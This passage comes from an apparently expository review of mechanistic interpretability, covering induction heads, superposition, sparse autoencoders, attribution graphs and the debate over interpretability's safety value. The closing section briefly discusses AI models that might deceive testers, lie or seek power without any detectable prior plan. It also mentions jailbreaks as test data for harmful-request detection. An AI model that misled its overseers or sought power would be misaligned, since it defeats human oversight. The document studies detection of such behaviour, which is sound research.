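Two groups changed how strongly induction heads develop by changing the training data, and they reached opposite conclusions. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training samples contribute most to an induction head in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For a sample z, they calculated

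influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇s

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on z, ∇s is the gradient of a score for how well the head does induction, and the matrix H describes how the loss curves. All three concern only the head's own weights. Apart from the correction for curvature, the result is positive if a training step on z would raise the head's score.

The most influential samples were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and nonsense strings that repeat the same few letters. Chen and colleagues retrained the models through the period when induction heads form. The heads formed later when they ignored the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, and sooner when they duplicated them. Ignoring or duplicating random samples made little difference. In-context learning rose and fell with the strength of the heads, which Chen and colleagues call direct causal evidence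 for the 2022 hypothesis.

The result is good evidence because it comes from an intervention on training, but the intervention changes more than the heads. Less repetitive text gives a model less training signal to learn any method of exploiting repetition, whichever components carry it out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the average loss on the first 50, which is similar but not identical to the token-loss difference.

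Sabry and Belz measured few-shot performance. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text alone and some with added snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice in a row. Snippets preceded half of the text samples at first, then steadily fewer, reaching zero by the end of training. Training used the same amount of computation for all models of a given size. A separate set of snippets repeated the 20 tokens backwards, but training on these produced almost no heads that copy in reverse.

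At the two smaller sizes, the snippets caused strong induction heads to appear in earlier layers. They did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Differences on standard benchmarks were tiny. On simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did best. That model also predicted ordinary text better, though it had seen more of it. Sabry and Belz conclude that a training method can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. Their evidence is weaker at 1 billion parameters, where induction activity peaked earlier and higher in the model trained on ordinary text.

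They then removed the strongest induction heads in every layer, or equally many random heads, and measured the change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction heads removed | With copying snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
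| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The losses appear to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding, especially since many of the tasks come from the same collection by Todd and colleagues. But Sabry and Belz do not report sparing function vector heads, so they may have removed some of those too. The results may also be noisy, since removing random heads apparently made the smallest model 17% more accurate.

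Together, the two studies fit the division Yin and Steinhardt found. Changes to the training data that strengthened induction improved models' use of context, as measured by loss, but did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy.

### Tasks that consist of repetition

Induction heads remain indispensable for tasks that mostly involve continuing a repeated pattern. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) arranged a few random tokens into chunks with different fixed orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and built sequences by shuffling many copies of these chunks together. The token after c is a in one chunk and b in another, so a head that attends equally to every token that has followed c cannot predict which comes next.

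Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict such sequences. After Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

The study also complicates the two-head mechanism. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend only to tokens from the right kind of chunk. They depended on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads, whose outputs indicate whether the current chunk is the same as the previous one. One of these heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When it was removed, the induction head in the next layer still found tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but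 it barely distinguished those in the right chunk from the rest. This suggests that the removed head did more than pass on the identity of the previous token, and that other previous-token heads may have supplied the basic match. A chain of such heads can carry information forward from several tokens back, which fits Redwood's finding that induction heads compare more than one token.

Bajaj and colleagues showed models a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle. Most models then favoured the word that had followed it in the list, although Llama showed almost no such preference and the base version of Mistral preferred to repeat the word itself. Removing the 100 strongest induction heads weakened the preference or nearly eliminated it, while removing random heads usually strengthened it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the probability of the next word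 fell from 0.4% with one induction head removed to 0.02% with 100 removed. Such low probabilities are unsurprising after a single repeated word.

They also gave Llama and Qwen ten examples, each a list of 14 letters followed by an exact copy. Removing induction heads hurt performance on this few-shot task more than removing random heads did. Whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads therefore varies with the task, and an average over many tasks can hide this.

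Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, report an apparently larger effect. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten examples, then asked it to label strings as patterned, such as "XHXH", or unpatterned, such as "ZEWF". Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing three or more of the model's 1,024 heads cut its success on patterned strings by about three quarters. However, they also found that the model had begun to produce broken text. The drop is therefore weak evidence about how the model recognizes patterns, since a model that cannot write a label will fail regardless. Doan and colleagues adapted their tasks from Crosbie and Shutova, and they did not exclude function vector heads from removal either.

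Components other than attention heads also matter. Doan and colleagues identified neurons in the MLP layers that fire more when a model starts to repeat itself. Turning off up to 250 of these neurons in the last fifth of the layers, in a model with more than 450,000 neurons, reduced success on patterned strings by up to 60%. Saldaña Ulloa compared removing the strongest induction head from each of several small models with removing the whole MLP block in the same layer. Removing the MLP block damaged copying as much or more. In the smallest Pythia model tested, it worsened the copying measure by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head. This shows that the attention-only models of 2021 omitted a component that real models need even for simple repetition, but not that MLPs do the copying, because an MLP block is much larger than a head.

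Removing the strongest head had only a weak effect in the GPT-2 models. This is not necessarily evidence against induction heads, because other heads may compensate for the one removed.

### One transition or several

Later work confirms that induction heads form early and quickly. In all seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw the strongest induction scores rise sharply and then level off or decline slightly. But few-shot accuracy kept improving gradually through training, so the early transition cannot account for most of the improvement.

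*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a previous-token head, which is half of the induction circuit, can form abruptly without the other half, the induction head. A common explanation for the sudden rise is instead that the two heads are useless without each other, so a model gains little until it has both. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues analysed a single attention layer trained to copy the previous token. They described its attention as a mixture of two patterns, one spread equally over every position and one focused only on the previous position. With little training data, the even pattern fits best. With more data, the previous-token pattern improves until the two are equally good, at around 300 training sequences in their main example, and the best solution jumps from the even pattern to the previous-token one. Experiments with ordinary training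 confirmed the jump.

The jump depends on softmax. In simpler "linear" attention, which omits it, the copying pattern emerged gradually. The analysis doesn't rule out the two-head explanation, because training directly rewarded the model for copying the previous token, which language-model training does not do.

A head can also change suddenly without a sudden change in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that influential samples were spread evenly through training. Samples from well before or after the rise worked about as well as those from within it, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during the rise. Evidence for the circuit seems to accumulate steadily until the model crosses some threshold. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed influential samples or added more.

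Xu examined ten snapshots each of three models that use about a billion parameters per token, to see whether induction heads form together with attention sinks. A sink is a head that gives much of its attention to the first token whatever the text says. In two models trained on the same collection of web text, the events were far apart:

| Model | At least three strong induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks | Ratio |
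|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens | 11.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens | 21 |

The first available snapshot of OLMoE is from 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed earlier and the true ratio may be larger. In the third model, Pythia 1B, strong induction heads first appeared in the snapshot at about 6 billion tokens, and sinks had begun to form by then. Xu had no snapshot between 1 and 6 billion tokens that could show which came first. The results suggest that attention patterns do not all form in one event, although Olsson and colleagues had made no claim about sinks.

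More surprisingly, the heads that perform induction change during training. Of the heads in either the earliest circuit or the final one, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost completely stopped doing induction by the end of training, and others had taken over. Some former induction heads became sinks. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token, and Xu found that the model still needed these heads for induction. Xu's classification had no category for function vectors, so it cannot show how many induction heads became function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt described. The number of induction heads can therefore stay the same while the circuit changes, and evidence from early in training may not apply to the finished model.

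Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning sometimes disappears if training continues long enough. Kapl and colleagues saw a similar decline in small transformers that learned to label handwritten characters. When each character always had the same label, the models first used the examples in their context but gradually memorised the labels instead. The grown and looped models kept more of their ability to learn from context than an ordinary model of the same depth.

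### Where the four claims stand

The causal claim needs two rows, because the answer depends on the measure.

| Claim | Best evidence | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads exist widely | High scores in at least seven model families (Yin and Steinhardt; Bajaj and colleagues; Xu) | Established |
| The two-head mechanism is right | Causal scrubbing in a two-layer model (*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*); removal of context-matching heads (Saanum and colleagues) | Right in outline but incomplete; real heads use more context and more than two components |
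| They cause the token-loss difference | Ablation with exclusion (Yin and Steinhardt; Kapl and colleagues); changes to training data (Chen and colleagues) | Supported as a contribution; their lead over function vector heads shrinks with size |
| They cause few-shot learning | Ablation with exclusion (Yin and Steinhardt; Kapl and colleagues) | Contradicted as a general claim above 1 billion parameters; still holds for tasks that are mostly repetition, and they may help function vector heads develop |
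| They form in one sharp transition with in-context learning | Snapshots from training (Yin and Steinhardt; Xu) | Early, rapid formation confirmed; few-shot accuracy improves gradually and the heads change later |

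## Extending circuit analysis to large models, 2022–2026

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. In 2020, the first step took Olah's group little work because they could use the parts the architecture supplied, neurons and the weights between them. This worked in the early layers of InceptionV1 but not in the MLP layers of language models, where few neurons had a single meaning. Later work found attention heads with several meanings too. After 2021, researchers still wanted to trace circuits between features and test them by intervention, but they needed a different way to split networks into parts.

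### Superposition

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had guessed that networks spread features over several neurons to save space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand fully. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover all five using a ReLU.

The result depended on how rare the features were. When they were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

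Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored point and that feature's direction. If feature 1 is present, this gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 and a ReLU then remove the interference.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
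|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 present: raw reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 present: raw reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it, though at 0.69 instead of 1. If features 1 and 3 occur together, the network misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. Such collisions become less frequent as features become rarer. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 81% of cases. That falls to 8% if each is present 10% of the time, and to 0.1% if each is present 1% of the time.

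Layers in real networks have many more dimensions than a plane. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. They showed that a toy network can even compute absolute values in superposition, but thought it very unclear how much of their toy-model work applies to real networks.

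A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds two cautions. First, finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because such neurons can also arise when features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Second, for some families of tasks, a network needs more neurons to compute every answer than a layer needs to hold the answers.

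### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds many features but only a few are active at once, it may be possible to recover them from the activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The team trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. The autoencoders ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team focused on one with 4,096.

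For a vector x of 512 activations, the autoencoder computes how active each feature i is, and then rebuilds x from the features' directions d_i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e · (x − b_d) + b_e)_i

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes the total activity of the features, and λ sets the balance between them.

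The pentagon shows why the second term is needed. The stored point for feature 1 equals 1 times its own direction, but it also equals 1.62 times the direction of feature 2 plus 1.62 times that of feature 5. Both descriptions reconstruct the point perfectly, but the first has a total activity of 1 and the second 3.24. The second term penalises total activity, so training favours the first description, which is correct. The penalty also distorts the answer a little. With λ = 0.2, the best activity for feature 1 is 0.9, because reducing it from 1 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error.

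Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder, a weak method built much like an MLP layer, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. They found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder had worked, and took no position on whether features are the network's real components or a convenient description.

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. That year, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Gorton also used them to search for the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1.

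Researchers using autoencoders still defined a feature as a direction, as in 2020, and still interpreted features by looking at what activated them. But the features now came from a second trained network. Its faults, according to Barez and colleagues, include features that never activate, duplicate features, feature splitting, feature absorption, and instability across training seeds.

In splitting, one concept breaks up into several narrower features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, and the features became narrower as they enlarged the set of learned features, called the dictionary. In absorption, specific features take over part of a general one, so a feature for American cities might cover all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

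The instability of autoencoders is the most serious problem for the claim that features are a network's basic units. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Because the model is the same in both cases, at least some of the difference must come from the autoencoders.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how an MLP layer produced them. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict its output, using a sparse set of features in between. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output at layer ℓ is

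ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} · a_k

and training minimizes

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ_i tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output, w_i holds all the outgoing weights of feature i, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so this penalty comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

If the transcoder's predictions take the place of every MLP output, the result is a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely it matched the original in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024:

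| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The team tested the 18-layer replacement model only on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of these prompts.

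The replacement model agrees with the original on half the prompts, which is too little to explain particular answers, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back what the transcoder missed as uninterpretable "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the model matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

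An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model on one prompt. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

which is the source's activation times the weight between the two features. A feature's incoming edges add up to its activation before the threshold. Cammarata and colleagues had used the same kind of sum in 2020 to see which earlier neurons made a curve detector fire. The graphs are much larger than the circuits of 2020, however. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

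### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorized a link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin".

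The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento".

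The swap is the best evidence, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team's technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on earlier features agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answers.

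In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified small groups of neurons that handle the same steps and changed the model's answer by intervening on them. This is some support for the universality of circuits, though both teams knew which intermediate step to look for.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does on those prompts. On a garbled request for malware, for example, almost all nodes over the garbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

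Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. In the graphs, one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they perturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby steps but a poor guide to long chains of steps.

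### Bringing attention back

The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues illustrated the problem with an induction task, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works. They conceded that this could be seen as "a kind of regression", since the methods of 2021 could explain the match in a small model.

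Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the 2021 formula for attention scores and replaced tokens with features. Apart from biases and errors, the score between positions i and j is

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(x_i) · f_b(x_j) · (d_aᵀ · W_QK · d_b)

Each term measures how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together contribute to the match. The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. To keep this manageable, it replaced the transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. No edge could then pass through a chain of heads, but edges through MLP layers were no longer simple sums.

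On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of heads moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activated a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". Another group attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly by looking for any name and partly by looking for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers prevented the most important 3–10% of heads from matching on the aunt-or-uncle feature, the model no longer repeated "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

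This is the two-step induction circuit, except that it matches by meaning. Olsson and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that large models' induction heads might work this way, and Kamath and colleagues supplied causal evidence from a commercial model. That model also matched tokens literally, much as the small models of 2021 did. When the prompt "Aunt Mary" came after "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary".

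The account is still incomplete. Attention depends on how the scores of different positions compare, but the method explains each score without automatically showing why other positions received less attention. The analysis also ignored token order, which would matter if the text named several aunts. The number of feature pairs grows quickly too, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs to consider. When the researchers intervened on some heads, later heads partly compensated. With the other heads' attention held fixed, the researchers could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

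### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried this before turning to autoencoders, training models in which few neurons fire at once. They abandoned the approach because neurons could have several meanings even without superposition.

The argument uses one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two situations.

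In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

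The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest part of the network that could perform it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

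The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The parts involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it might also be possible to understand most of what they do outside this task.

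Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, a model averaged a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Suppose it writes two when the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes a short nested list correctly. Two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so it should write one bracket where a long nested list needs two. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made that mistake. Extra brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake of writing two brackets where one was needed. Olah and colleagues had called for this kind of test in 2020.

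The models are far from practical use. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each one. For harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes.

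To learn about ordinary models, the team also trained sparse models alongside them, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When the team changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, with colons at the ends of lines, had a smaller effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but do not show that the models use the same circuits.

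### Circuit research in 2020 and 2026

| | Circuits thread, 2020 | Attribution graphs | Weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | The network's own neurons | Features learned by a second network | The network's own neurons and channels |
| Connections | Weights | Weights multiplied by activations on a prompt | Weights |
| Interpretation | By hand | By hand, with growing automation | By hand, after automatic pruning |
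| Scope | Any image | One prompt | One simple task |
| Subject | An existing image classifier | Existing language models, including commercial ones | Small models trained for the purpose |

The move from neurons to learned features now looks less settled than it did in 2024. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, after the MLP layer had mixed their activations to write to the residual stream. Measuring activations before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "is" and "are" to match the subject. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

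Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features beat neurons on every measure they used, including how easy they were to interpret. Both results can hold, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders instead of cross-layer transcoders, and mainly measured the size and accuracy of circuits on a simple grammar task. A small circuit is easier to study, but each of its neurons may still have several meanings.

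The weights between learned features have been harder to use than those between neurons in InceptionV1. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many were to features for unrelated concepts. Weighting the connections by how often the features are active together removed much of this interference, but the results then depended heavily on the data. The weighting also hid inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. It could therefore miss structures like the dog-head circuit of 2020, in which the detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other.

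Training models with sparse weights may let researchers interpret individual weights again. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models, including a small Pythia model.

Researchers are automating some of the manual work. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) automated part of the interpretation of attribution graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that traces a graph, groups its nodes and has a language model describe each group, and tests it on questions about state capitals. Interpretations need checking whether a person or a model produces them. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they at first thought a feature responded to sums ending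 in 5, when it actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Such an exhaustive test is impossible for a subject like refusal.

Attribution graphs are also starting to cover longer text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages over whole turns of a conversation instead of tracing every token. In one test, a model received twelve paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each meant to draw on a particular paragraph. For every question, the share of influence traced to the intended paragraph was higher than it was for a neutral question.

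Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit found on some prompts holds for others, using six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of the attention heads and MLP blocks, and they defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples. Under their main method, 89% of the components selected for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. When they built circuits from individual neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit.

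The circuits found depended more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two methods of estimating importance gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods gave circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani's preliminary tests suggest that circuits of learned features also fail to be both consistent and specific.

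## The dispute over whether the research programme has delivered, 2023–2026

People judge whether mechanistic interpretability has delivered by different standards. Some ask whether its findings are true, some whether its methods work on the largest models, and some whether it makes AI systems safer. Success by one standard doesn't guarantee success by another. The finding that language models contain induction heads is true, since they exist in at least seven model families. But nobody can read these heads from the weights of a large model the way Elhage and colleagues did with a small one. The newer methods explain one prompt at a time, and only part of what the model does on it. Even with a complete account of induction heads, a safety team would not know what to do with them.

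In 2020, Olah and colleagues wanted to judge the work by whether its claims were true, but since 2023 the dispute has mostly been about safety.

### Early doubts

Nanda had published a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed most of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie's main objection was that simpler methods would probably achieve the same goals better. Segerie argued, for example, that if DeepMind announced that one of its models was deceptive, the company would more likely have found out by prompting the model than by studying its circuits.

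Nanda's list included induction heads as evidence that interpretability could help predict future systems, because they show that a model can gain an ability suddenly. Segerie replied that anyone could have seen this by measuring the loss and testing whether the model copies random tokens, and that interpretability added only that induction heads appear at the same time. This reply fairly describes how people noticed the sudden change, but it omits the smeared-key experiment, in which Olsson and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to predict the effect of a change in architecture. That prediction was correct, but it concerned a one-layer model and was much narrower than a forecast of what future systems will do.

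Segerie also criticised the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might mean the system is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. Segerie also borrowed an argument about deception from Evan Hubinger, that a model that would seize power if it got the chance need not contain any plan to do so beforehand, so there may be nothing to find.

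In a comment on Segerie's post, Richard Ngo objected that this is the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine in advance. That is true of many breakthroughs, but it supports all basic research equally, not the study of circuits in particular. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers a narrower reply. Segerie claims that interpretability would fail to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of cases, so its defenders can rely on plausible assumptions drawn from current models without addressing every exception.

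### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

In 2023, both sides were mostly arguing about the future, but by March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had results on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already be able to match existing methods on some useful task.

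They chose the task of recognising harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. The team expected a classifier that used only a few interpretable features to perform well on this unfamiliar data, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

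Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of request. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new requests of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

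Another test suggested one reason. If x is the original vector of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and w is the vector of the probe's weights, then

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

Probes given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which leaves out the error term, did significantly worse on the new kinds of request. The autoencoder therefore seems to have discarded information needed for the task.

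Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the autoencoder could be working properly while the linear probe combines many concepts. Autoencoder features did help them quickly find flaws in the data, such as prompts in one dataset that ended in brackets. Fixing these flaws may have helped the linear probe too, by removing patterns that could have misled it. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well.

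The DeepMind team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority. It thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, though it did not call them useless. A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether autoencoders find true features at all. In their tests on artificial data with known features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. How much this matters for language models depends on how closely the artificial data resembles real activations. Researchers cannot run the same check on a real model because nobody knows its true features.

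### An MRI for AI, or a misguided quest

A month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. His best argument is that testing a model's behaviour is unreliable when the fault is a tendency to mislead the tester, much as one can't identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

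Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but feared that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged companies to invest more and governments to require disclosure of safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which might give interpretability research another year or two. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

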